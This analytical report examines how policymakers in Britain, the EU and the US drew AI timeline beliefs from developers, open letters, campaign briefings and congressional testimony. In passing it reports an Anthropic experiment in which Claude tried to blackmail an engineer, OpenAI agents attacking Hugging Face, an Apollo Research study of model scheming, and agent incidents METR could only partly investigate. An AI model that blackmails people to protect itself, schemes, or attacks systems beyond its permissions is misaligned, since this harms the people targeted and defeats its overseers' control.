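What Sunak and Clifford did later has made the complaint look stronger. In September 2025, ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, published its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) on a paid post for Sunak at Anthropic. Clifford has since joined the company as managing director of international affairs, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. Sunak told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", and praised companies for volunteering their models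 for tests. The two men's recollections of 2023 now come from people on a developer's payroll, including Sunak's remark to Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that he wished he had said more to the country about the coming change, though none of this shows what either man wanted in 2023.

### From promised access to government testing

The government's best answer to the critics is that it used its access to the developers to rely less on their word. Hogarth said that he had hired a team of AI researchers in 11 weeks, according to the University of Birmingham. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. It later gained enough standing to be the only organisation outside the United States given early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

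But the companies set many of the terms. According to TIME, officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself. The companies refused, fearing theft and similar demands from other governments. Officials dropped the request once they saw that a chat interface would be enough for their planned tests, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They also worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests, and the testers would type in no classified information. For example, they would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

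The arrangement let Britain gather its own evidence about AI models, but only with the consent of the companies that owned them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". By February 2025, the government had another reason to stay on good terms with the labs. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the government had signed up Anthropic to help transform public services.

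## The 2023 extinction-risk statement and its use with lawmakers

On 30 May 2023, six days after Sunak met the three chief executives, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures had signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

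The 2023 statement contains no date and doesn't mention AGI, so no one could have learned from it when AGI would arrive, but it may have made officials more willing to ask. Two European leaders quoted it within months, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, later used it to persuade parliamentarians in a series of meetings. The group's accounts of those meetings describe in unusual detail how a warning about advanced AI persuades a legislator, though ControlAI wrote them itself.

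### The pause letter

The statement was the second big appeal of that spring. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. The letter also called for policies including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

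Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the open letter launched, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). By 5 May, the letter had 27,565 signatories.

The letter's drafters claimed that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", whereas the later statement included no claim about how far AI had come. They supported this with two papers on GPT-4, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. So even people who wanted to stop the developers relied on the developers' evidence about what the models could do.

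The White House was polite about the letter but did nothing new in response. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre said the administration's existing blueprint already addressed a number of the challenges it raised, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. At the next day's briefing, a reporter quoted a researcher who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Jean-Pierre and several others in the room chuckled, as Asher reports in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023). She was partly laughing at the reporter's delivery, and the prediction was far more extreme than anything in the letter, but she probably would not have chuckled at a question about nuclear war.

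### Hinton's resignation

On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton said on Twitter that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had acted very responsibly. Hinton's research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, so officials could not easily dismiss him as someone who didn't understand the technology.

Hinton also told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but that he obviously no longer thought so, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He publicly changed his mind as he was leaving his job at Google, an AI developer. He didn't give a new estimate, so an official who trusted him completely would have learned only that 30 to 50 years was too long.

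His main argument was easy to follow. He suggested comparing current AI with AI five years earlier and projecting the difference forwards. That works only if progress continues at a similar pace, and whether it would was one of the things officials needed to find out.

### Why a sentence without a date could still matter

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its statement short. Its staff wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They hoped to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, pointed out that the statement did not specify how AI could cause extinction. The statement also proposed no policy, whereas the pause letter would have required the leading labs to halt their main project.

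That presumably made it much easier for developers to sign. Kevin Scott of Microsoft did, as did a few serving politicians, including Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, and that the center's staff had verified the signatories by email or through personal contact.

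The statement is so short that it fits almost any timeline. Someone who saw a 1% chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the 2080s could have signed it in good faith, because even a small chance of extinction is worth a lot of effort to avoid. Many signatories may well have expected AGI to take decades, as AI researchers generally did in the survey Grace's team ran in October 2023.

Any effect on officials' timelines was therefore indirect. The signatures showed that people with impressive credentials took very powerful AI seriously enough to want governments to act now. Their position is hard to reconcile with the Obama White House's advice that such worries "should have little impact on current policy". The signatures also made the subject respectable. In March, an official who asked colleagues when machines might outsmart people risked the kind of reaction the reporter got from Jean-Pierre.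 By June, the same official could point to a list with Hinton and Bengio at the top.

But officials who asked the question had to look elsewhere for an answer, and some people were ready to give dates. In the week after the statement came out, Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser, warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). He was forecasting dangerous capabilities, which AI might acquire well before AGI, but a minister could easily have missed the difference.

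### Sunak and von der Leyen quote it

Sunak alluded to the statement on 7 June, eight days after it came out, when he told Sky News that "the creators themselves" had described risks on a scale with nuclear war and pandemics. That was a little stronger than what they signed. They had asked for AI to receive a similar priority, which someone can want even for a danger that is less likely or further off. Sunak's reading was an easy one to make because the Center for AI Safety's own headline had used the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War".

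He also said that these warnings were why he had been "bringing the companies together", although he had met the three executives before the statement came out.

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak read out the whole one-sentence statement in a speech that the UK government published before the Bletchley summit. He added that nobody needed to be "losing sleep over" this risk right now, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he was acting anyway because "so many of the biggest developers" had warned of the risk themselves. By his own account, the signatures mattered to him a good deal, especially the developers', but they don't seem to have convinced him that AGI was close.

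Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in full in her State of the Union address on 13 September. She too listed developers first among its signatories, ahead of academics and other experts. She then said that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", leaving a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. This is closer to a belief about timelines than anything in Sunak's speech, but it can't have come from the statement, and she gave no source. Three days before the address, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she had called it "telling" that even the makers of AI wanted political leaders to regulate it.

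In the September address she then proposed an international scientific body for AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But the Commission had presented its AI Act long before the statement, and Sunak had announced his summit in June. Politicians often quote authorities to support what they already want to do. The speeches show that both leaders found the statement useful, but are weak evidence that it changed either leader's mind.

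### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, says it began with no contacts in the British Parliament. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

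García Martínez explained her method in an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). If she began by saying that AI posed an extinction risk, the lawmaker would ask how, and she felt she lacked the authority to make the case convincingly on her own. So she began by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed the 2023 statement, and showed the lawmaker the list. (Hinton and Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes in 2024, after they had signed.) Some lawmakers were surprised, and a few remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. She then explained how companies develop advanced AI and why this worried the signatories.

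She then brought in other material, including polls, press cuttings and an experiment by Apollo Research on whether models scheme. She also recommends quoting Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of AGI would be "catastrophic". But Kyle was citing a report led by Bengio, whose name was already on the list. A lawmaker might have thought that scientists and the government had reached the same conclusion separately, when the government had partly got it from the scientists.

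García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn, since an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", a view she found relatively common. A parliamentarian assured her that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it.

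Lawmakers who had asked ChatGPT to write a speech in their style were often surprised by the result, but García Martínez didn't think this gave them much sense of what AGI would bring. She joked that one robot doing a backflip conveys that better than any polished pitch.

Several staffers and MPs had warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Yet after the first 70 or so briefings, one in three of the lawmakers briefed had publicly backed ControlAI's campaign statement. By February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters. García Martínez prefers to count signatures because parliamentarians are usually polite and rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid.

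### The objection that executives are hyping AI

Some parliamentarians replied that technology executives were exaggerating the power of AI to attract investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern but answers that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton have given the same warnings, and that Hinton left Google to do so. García Martínez adds that current and former company employees have also spoken out, and that some were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars.

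This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are insincere, since people who forfeit shares are unlikely to be trying to profit from hype. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the warnings are wrong, because sincere people often make bad forecasts. Lawmakers who rely on it also have to discount some of the most surprising names on the list, those of the executives. According to García Martínez, lawmakers were unsettled partly because "the very people building this technology" had signed. The executives' names probably made lawmakers pay attention, but lawmakers had to rely on scientists and former employees for reassurance that the warning was honest.

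### What lawmakers signed

ControlAI's campaign statement is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. It opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whether or not they are right. The next two sentences cover the benefits of specialised AI and how superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last is a request for the government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

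An MP could support all of that while believing that superintelligence is a century away. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the push in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026) that "we have no idea when these systems could come into play" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She was also worried about Britain's reliance on American and Chinese models, and wanted more investment in British AI. If the campaign's most prominent supporter has no date in mind, the number of signatures is very weak evidence of when the signatories expect superintelligence.

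The signatures are better evidence that lawmakers came to take superintelligence seriously. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says that the team often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks and who leave the meeting as supporters. This is roughly the before-and-after evidence needed, although it comes from the people doing the persuading. A view formed in 45 minutes after hearing one side could also fade quickly, but for some supporters it evidently lasted, because they went on to speak in debates. Proposing legislation takes more commitment than backing a statement, and in March 2026 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.

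ControlAI had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these lawmakers would have changed their minds without a briefing. Those it briefed had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to persuasion than their colleagues. García Martínez acknowledges that other things helped, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI could have separated the effect of its briefings from these other influences by inviting a random half of the lawmakers on its list first, then asking everyone on the list a few months later when they expected AGI.

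### An assessment by the campaign's allies

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It is only partly an outside view, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

By their count, ControlAI had 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three full-time advisers. They judge this to be at or near the top of their set for speed. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. But lgonza and the co-author start the clock in December 2024, whereas García Martínez says that she began briefing lawmakers and asking for their support that September. Starting then makes it about twenty months. The comparison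 also looks less flattering if one counts only MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 of them in about a year, and ControlAI had roughly 46, or 7% of the Commons. (The People's Pledge had a far more familiar cause and better-connected leaders, so this is still a respectable result for ControlAI.)

The post also gives a conversion rate of about 48.5%, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported in 2025. The rate excludes lawmakers who signed without a meeting or before one started. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings ControlAI reports would have produced fewer than 80 supporters, so more than a third of the 125 probably signed without being won over by a briefing. This matches García Martínez's account that recruitment sped up once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, because members introduced their colleagues and felt safer joining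 people they trusted. The names of other MPs had begun to lend the campaign credibility, as the names on the 2023 list had. This is an effective way to build a coalition, but it means an outsider can infer less from each new signature about what the signatory thinks of the evidence.

ControlAI's warnings about extinction also reached few ministers, who heard about AI mainly from companies. lgonza and the co-author report that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable because ControlAI was aiming at backbenchers.

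### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent successor to the 2023 statement is the call to prohibit superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want the ban to stay until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by political figures including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and seven former members of Congress. The Future of Life Institute reported nearly 65,000 signatures that autumn, and the total later passed 134,000.

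In substance, this is closer to the pause letter than to the extinction statement, because it would stop developers from doing what several of them say they intend to do. The signatories the institute highlighted include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. Campaigners therefore can't tell lawmakers that the heads of the three companies agree with it.

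Unlike the 2023 sentence, the new statement came with a rough date. Its drafters wrote that leading companies were racing to build superintelligence within "the coming decade", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. This described the companies' goal and was not an independent forecast, so an official who took a timeline from the document would have been relying on the developers' own timeline, relayed by people who wanted to stop them.

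## Testimony and briefings in the US Congress

Since 2023, witnesses, some of them under oath, have told members of Congress that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, that companies could plausibly build AGI within three years, and that there was about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator who chaired several of the early hearings, repeated witnesses' forecasts more than once, but he tended to keep the earliest date and leave out some of what the witness had said about it.

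### The first hearings, May to July 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eight days before he met Sunak. His written testimony described existing models modestly, as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" similar to a phone's autocomplete but much larger and more complex, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I*. That description did not suggest that AGI was close. His admission that AI could go badly wrong was better remembered. Bengio quoted it to the same subcommittee in July, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Blumenthal still citing Altman's "worst fear" sixteen months after Altman testified.

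The hearing on 25 July dealt more directly with timing. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Dario Amodei talked mostly about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make one. They found that models at the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years.

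Amodei's forecast was an extrapolation, but his opening statement gave the senators only the latest data point, so they couldn't tell how fast the models were improving and could test the forecast only by waiting. Anthropic had good reason to keep the details of weapons research private, and Amodei said that the government officials it had briefed all found the results disquieting. He put the risks from "truly autonomous models" somewhat further off, perhaps not "a whole lot more" than two to three years. He didn't explain the basis for this estimate, and by the end of the hearing he was calling the extra period "unspecified".

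Yoshua Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers used to think human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive "within a few years or decades". He attributed the change to their surprise at the leap to systems like ChatGPT. Legislators could check whether researchers had changed their minds. Grace's survey three months later found that they had, though their combined forecast of 2047 was much closer to Bengio's "decades" than to his "few years".

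Stuart Russell gave the clearest definition of the three, describing AGI as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". He gave no date, but told the senators that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon" and that language models were a piece of the puzzle, though nobody yet knew how it fitted. He also said that roughly $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. A staffer could have looked into that figure quickly, but spending doesn't show how close companies are to AGI.

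Blumenthal, who had read the written statements beforehand, said in his opening remarks that a number of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, or possibly less. Amodei's estimate was two to three years. Later, speaking of "superhuman AI", Blumenthal told the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." He thought it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said that in the hearing. He seems to have applied Amodei's estimate for biological weapons to a much more powerful kind of AI. Bengio politely corrected him, saying that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict".

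A chief executive testified to the Senate under oath, as Hogarth had recommended that April. The chairman told him when superhuman AI would arrive but did not ask for his estimate.

The Press Herald reported after the hearing that politicians were citing the researchers' shortened timelines as a reason to pass legislation. That description fits Blumenthal, but he also cited job losses, election fraud and the failure to regulate social media. He would probably have wanted a new regulator even without any forecast of superhuman AI.

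### Former insiders in September 2024

Blumenthal opened a hearing on 17 September 2024 by saying that AGI in 10 or 20 years was no longer far off, and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" before his committee.

Blumenthal very probably took his two ranges for when AGI could arrive from the written statement of Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, defined AGI as "AI that is roughly as smart as a human". She wrote that many scientists and engineers at the leading companies thought they could achieve it within 10 or 20 years, "and some in as little as 1-3 years". Blumenthal gave the same ranges in the same order.

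Toner was reporting what other people believed. She herself did not know how long there was to prepare, and thought human-level AI within a decade or two was a real possibility. Blumenthal presented the opinion of some company staff as the latest prediction before a Senate committee. He didn't make anything up, but a colleague listening to him would have thought that a witness expected AGI by 2027.

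Toner wrote with unusual frankness that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that there was no high-quality, neutral method for deciding between them. Her evidence was her long acquaintance with people in the industry and more than ten years of steady progress in AI. The senators could see the progress for themselves, but they would have needed something like an inexpensive, anonymous survey of the companies' researchers to find out how many staff expected AGI within three years.

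Another witness at the hearing, William Saunders, did give his own forecast. He had worked at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He thought it plausible that someone could build such a system "in as little as three years", although significant gaps remained.

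Saunders's main evidence was o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He had trained for years as a teenager for an international computer science competition, and he told the senators that OpenAI's systems had jumped from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. Legislators could check this claim against OpenAI's announcement, which described a less impressive result. OpenAI reported that a version of o1 reached a gold-medal score when allowed 10,000 attempts at each problem, but did about as well as the median contestant under the contest's normal limit of 50. That was still remarkable for 2024, but a senator who heard only "gold medal" would have overestimated the model.

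When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders said he had put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. He added that it would probably take longer, and that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. An AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without being AGI, so this isn't quite a forecast of AGI. But it gives a rough idea of how likely he may have meant by "plausible", which was probably a good deal less likely than "the latest prediction" suggests.

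Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he found these witnesses more credible than the executives who had testified earlier. The executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", he said, and the former insiders didn't have quite the same one. Saunders testified that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. He and Toner were therefore more independent than Altman or Amodei, though Saunders still relied on OpenAI's announcement for his best evidence. Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left AI companies over safety concerns, and an engineer who had left because AGI seemed 40 years away would probably not have been invited. One witness, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, did express some doubt, saying that she didn't know what human-level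 intelligence would mean for an AI system.

The hearings don't show that Blumenthal's own timeline changed. If he had firmly believed in July 2023 that superhuman AI was a couple of years away, then fourteen months later he should have expected it within about a year. Instead he said one to three years, because that was the figure he had been given. At the end of the 2024 hearing he called the date of human-level AI "the 64 billion question", then agreed with a witness that the date wasn't that important because AI was already causing harm. The forecasts seem to have helped him express an urgency he already felt.

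### National security witnesses in 2025

In testimony on 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon, asked what the government would do if "in the next few years" a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Posing this as a question let him avoid predicting a date. His testimony, published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), then described five problems that AGI might cause: a sudden decisive weapon, such as a first cyberattack that overwhelms an enemy's defences; a shift in the balance of power; step-by-step help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons; AI systems that act on their own; and instability as countries race to get there first.

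Mitre assigned no probability to the scenario in his spoken statement, so senators had no forecast to check. They could judge only whether the scenario made sense and whether the government was ready for it. That probably made the testimony easier to accept, since someone who thought the scenario had a 5% chance of happening could still agree that the Pentagon should have a plan.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) lists only two senators as present, Jacky Rosen and the chairman, Mike Rounds. Four months later Rounds proposed the Pentagon's AGI steering committee. RAND's Mitre had urged the government to understand the technology and prepare for contingencies, including an unexpected Chinese lead, and the steering committee's tasks are similar. It is plausible that Mitre persuaded Rounds, but a chairman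 normally has a say in which witnesses to invite, so Rounds may well have been interested in AGI before he heard from RAND.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the most specific date at a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China. He said that companies could build "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. Members could check the forecast in about eighteen months, but they would have difficulty judging whether it had come true because no one could measure a model against Clark's comparison.

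The remarks quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* suggest that the members paid more attention to the danger of AGI than to when it would arrive. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified at the hearing. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told him that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats "we face right now". She then asked whether a country could lose control of its own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, told Beall that the hearing had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

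These are good examples of members adopting what a witness told them, since Tokuda named the witness and repeated his claim. But "right now" could refer to the threat or to the need to respond, and neither she nor Johnson said when they expected superintelligence. The hearing also wasn't the source of everything members said at it, because some arrived with their own material. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was already working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act.

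### Closed briefings

Legislators also hear from developers and researchers in private, usually without a public record. Blumenthal said in 2024 that Altman had described an earlier version of OpenAI's technology to him in his office and assured him that there would be safeguards. In 2023 he referred to a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its models for biological dangers. Senators may therefore have heard an argument in private before it appeared in a hearing transcript, and the private conversation may have been more persuasive.

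One closed event produced a public report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). On 18 September 2025, the federation brought about 80 people to the Capitol to discuss AGI. They included Democratic Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, as well as experts from RAND and other institutions. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future of Life Institute partnered with the federation on the event and helped fund it.

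The participants heard a more balanced account of timelines than Blumenthal had given. Some speakers pointed out that AGI forecasts had a poor record and warned against basing policy on any one of them. Several others replied that experts' forecasts had kept getting shorter. The federation compared Altman's suggestion that AGI could arrive within this decade with sceptics' estimates of ten to twenty years, and noted that some people thought the concept too incoherent to be useful. There was broad agreement on "no-regrets" steps, worth taking whichever forecast was right, which is much the same approach as Mitre's.

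The evidence came from a fairly small group of people. The federation cited a blog post by Toner for the claim that experts' timelines had shortened. One speaker defined AGI as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, which is very close to Mitre's scenario from six months earlier. Whether the speaker was from RAND is unknown because of the Chatham House Rule, but a member of Congress who heard both could easily have taken the same argument for two independent ones.

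The event is also poor evidence that anyone persuaded Foster or Lieu. Foster is a physicist, and Lieu, who has a computer science degree, had signed the extinction statement more than two years earlier. Members like these can follow some of the technical evidence without a witness to interpret it, and they may have helped bring the subject to their colleagues. Technical training isn't enough to know when AGI will arrive, though, since AI researchers themselves disagree about it.

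A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI forecasting. None of them worked for a developer, but the panel included no one who expected slow progress.

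### Hawley and Kokotajlo in September 2026

By 2026, some members were raising the worst outcomes themselves. At a House roundtable in April, shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research. Eric Burlison, who was counted in the scan of Congress as taking AGI seriously, praised the industry and asked what districts could do to attract AI firms.

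Hawley's case is more informative because dated statements exist from before and after. In July 2023 he listed his AI priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and described the "true nightmare" as a few companies and governments controlling the technology. In September 2026, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, he opened an investigation into OpenAI, whose AI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote to Altman that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI" and mentioned warnings that week from Anthropic researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked the investigation to a former Anthropic researcher's remark that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

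Hawley clearly had a new concern, and he said researchers' warnings were part of the reason. But he was writing about a real attack, and it's hard to say how much attention he would have paid to the researchers if it hadn't happened. It's also hard to say whether he agreed with the former researcher about when AGI would arrive.

Three weeks later, on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo testified before Hawley's subcommittee. Part of his job at OpenAI had been to forecast AI, and after resigning he founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit known for its forecasts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence, which by his definition must also be faster and cheaper than people, and that they planned to do it by automating AI research. His own guess was an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that they would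 succeed in automating AI research.

That date is for automated research, and he expected superintelligence to come later. The forecast is still better than most earlier ones because he gave a probability and made clear that it was a personal guess. A senator who reported it as "superintelligence by 2028" would repeat the mistake Blumenthal made in 2023.

As evidence, Kokotajlo said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI, and that these companies had begun training AI to do the rest of the research process. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so his inside knowledge was getting old. He therefore quoted a recent public statement in which OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. The senators could confirm that Selsam had written this, but without inside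 access they couldn't confirm how close the companies were to automating the remaining work, which matters most for the forecast.

Kokotajlo told them that outsiders were getting too little access. He said that METR, the evaluation group, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and had only six days on site. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park after a worker's death and forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. METR needs a company's permission for this kind of work, but Congress can subpoena the company.

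## Compute and benchmark trends in the Biden White House

Members of Congress mostly heard forecasts from visiting witnesses, but a few of the Biden White House's own staff already thought AI would become very powerful when they joined, and they worked to convince their superiors. The best known of them is Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University academic who joined in 2021 and later became the president's special adviser on AI.

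On 4 March 2025, about six weeks after Buchanan left office, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with him, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* reports that he thought it might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* says he expected it before the end of the decade and had been trying to get journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously.

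Buchanan was giving his own view as a private citizen, although the interview's title suggests an official finding. Three months earlier, while he still worked at the White House, he talked about general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion" in *International AI Policy* (2024), a conversation at the Washington think tank CSIS. An official who never mentions AGI in public may be avoiding the subject because they are still in office.

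### The evidence Buchanan cited

Buchanan told Klein that one could reasonably "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology would arrive soon, even with no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who puts the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero, quoted the remark in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* and welcomed it as humility about timing. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do. Klein's reading fits the words better, since Buchanan thought the arrival could be inferred from a graph.

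In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan explained which graphs had persuaded him. The strongest technical signal, he said, was OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws (the predictable gains from more training compute), whose authors included Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and gave him more confidence that large investments would pay off. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

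Published research had convinced Buchanan of AI's importance before he had a government job, and more than two years before ChatGPT, so he isn't quite an example of an official whose mind changed in office. It is less clear when he came to expect AGI by a particular date, because someone who believes that compute matters could hold almost any view about when AGI will arrive.

In these two conversations, he cited only public evidence of AI's progress, not classified findings or companies' private forecasts, though he may well have seen both. He also didn't rely on daily use of the models, which he said were unavailable on government computers for basically his whole time at the White House.

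To show that AI progress wasn't slowing, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Google's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply matrices 23% better than the method people had used for fifty years. He had combined two separate results that Google had publicly reported. AlphaEvolve found a slightly more efficient way to multiply one kind of small matrix, and it also made one piece of Google's training code 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini models by about 1%. Both were real achievements, but a 1% reduction in training time is much weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development than the 23% improvement Buchanan described.

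### From staff to the national security adviser

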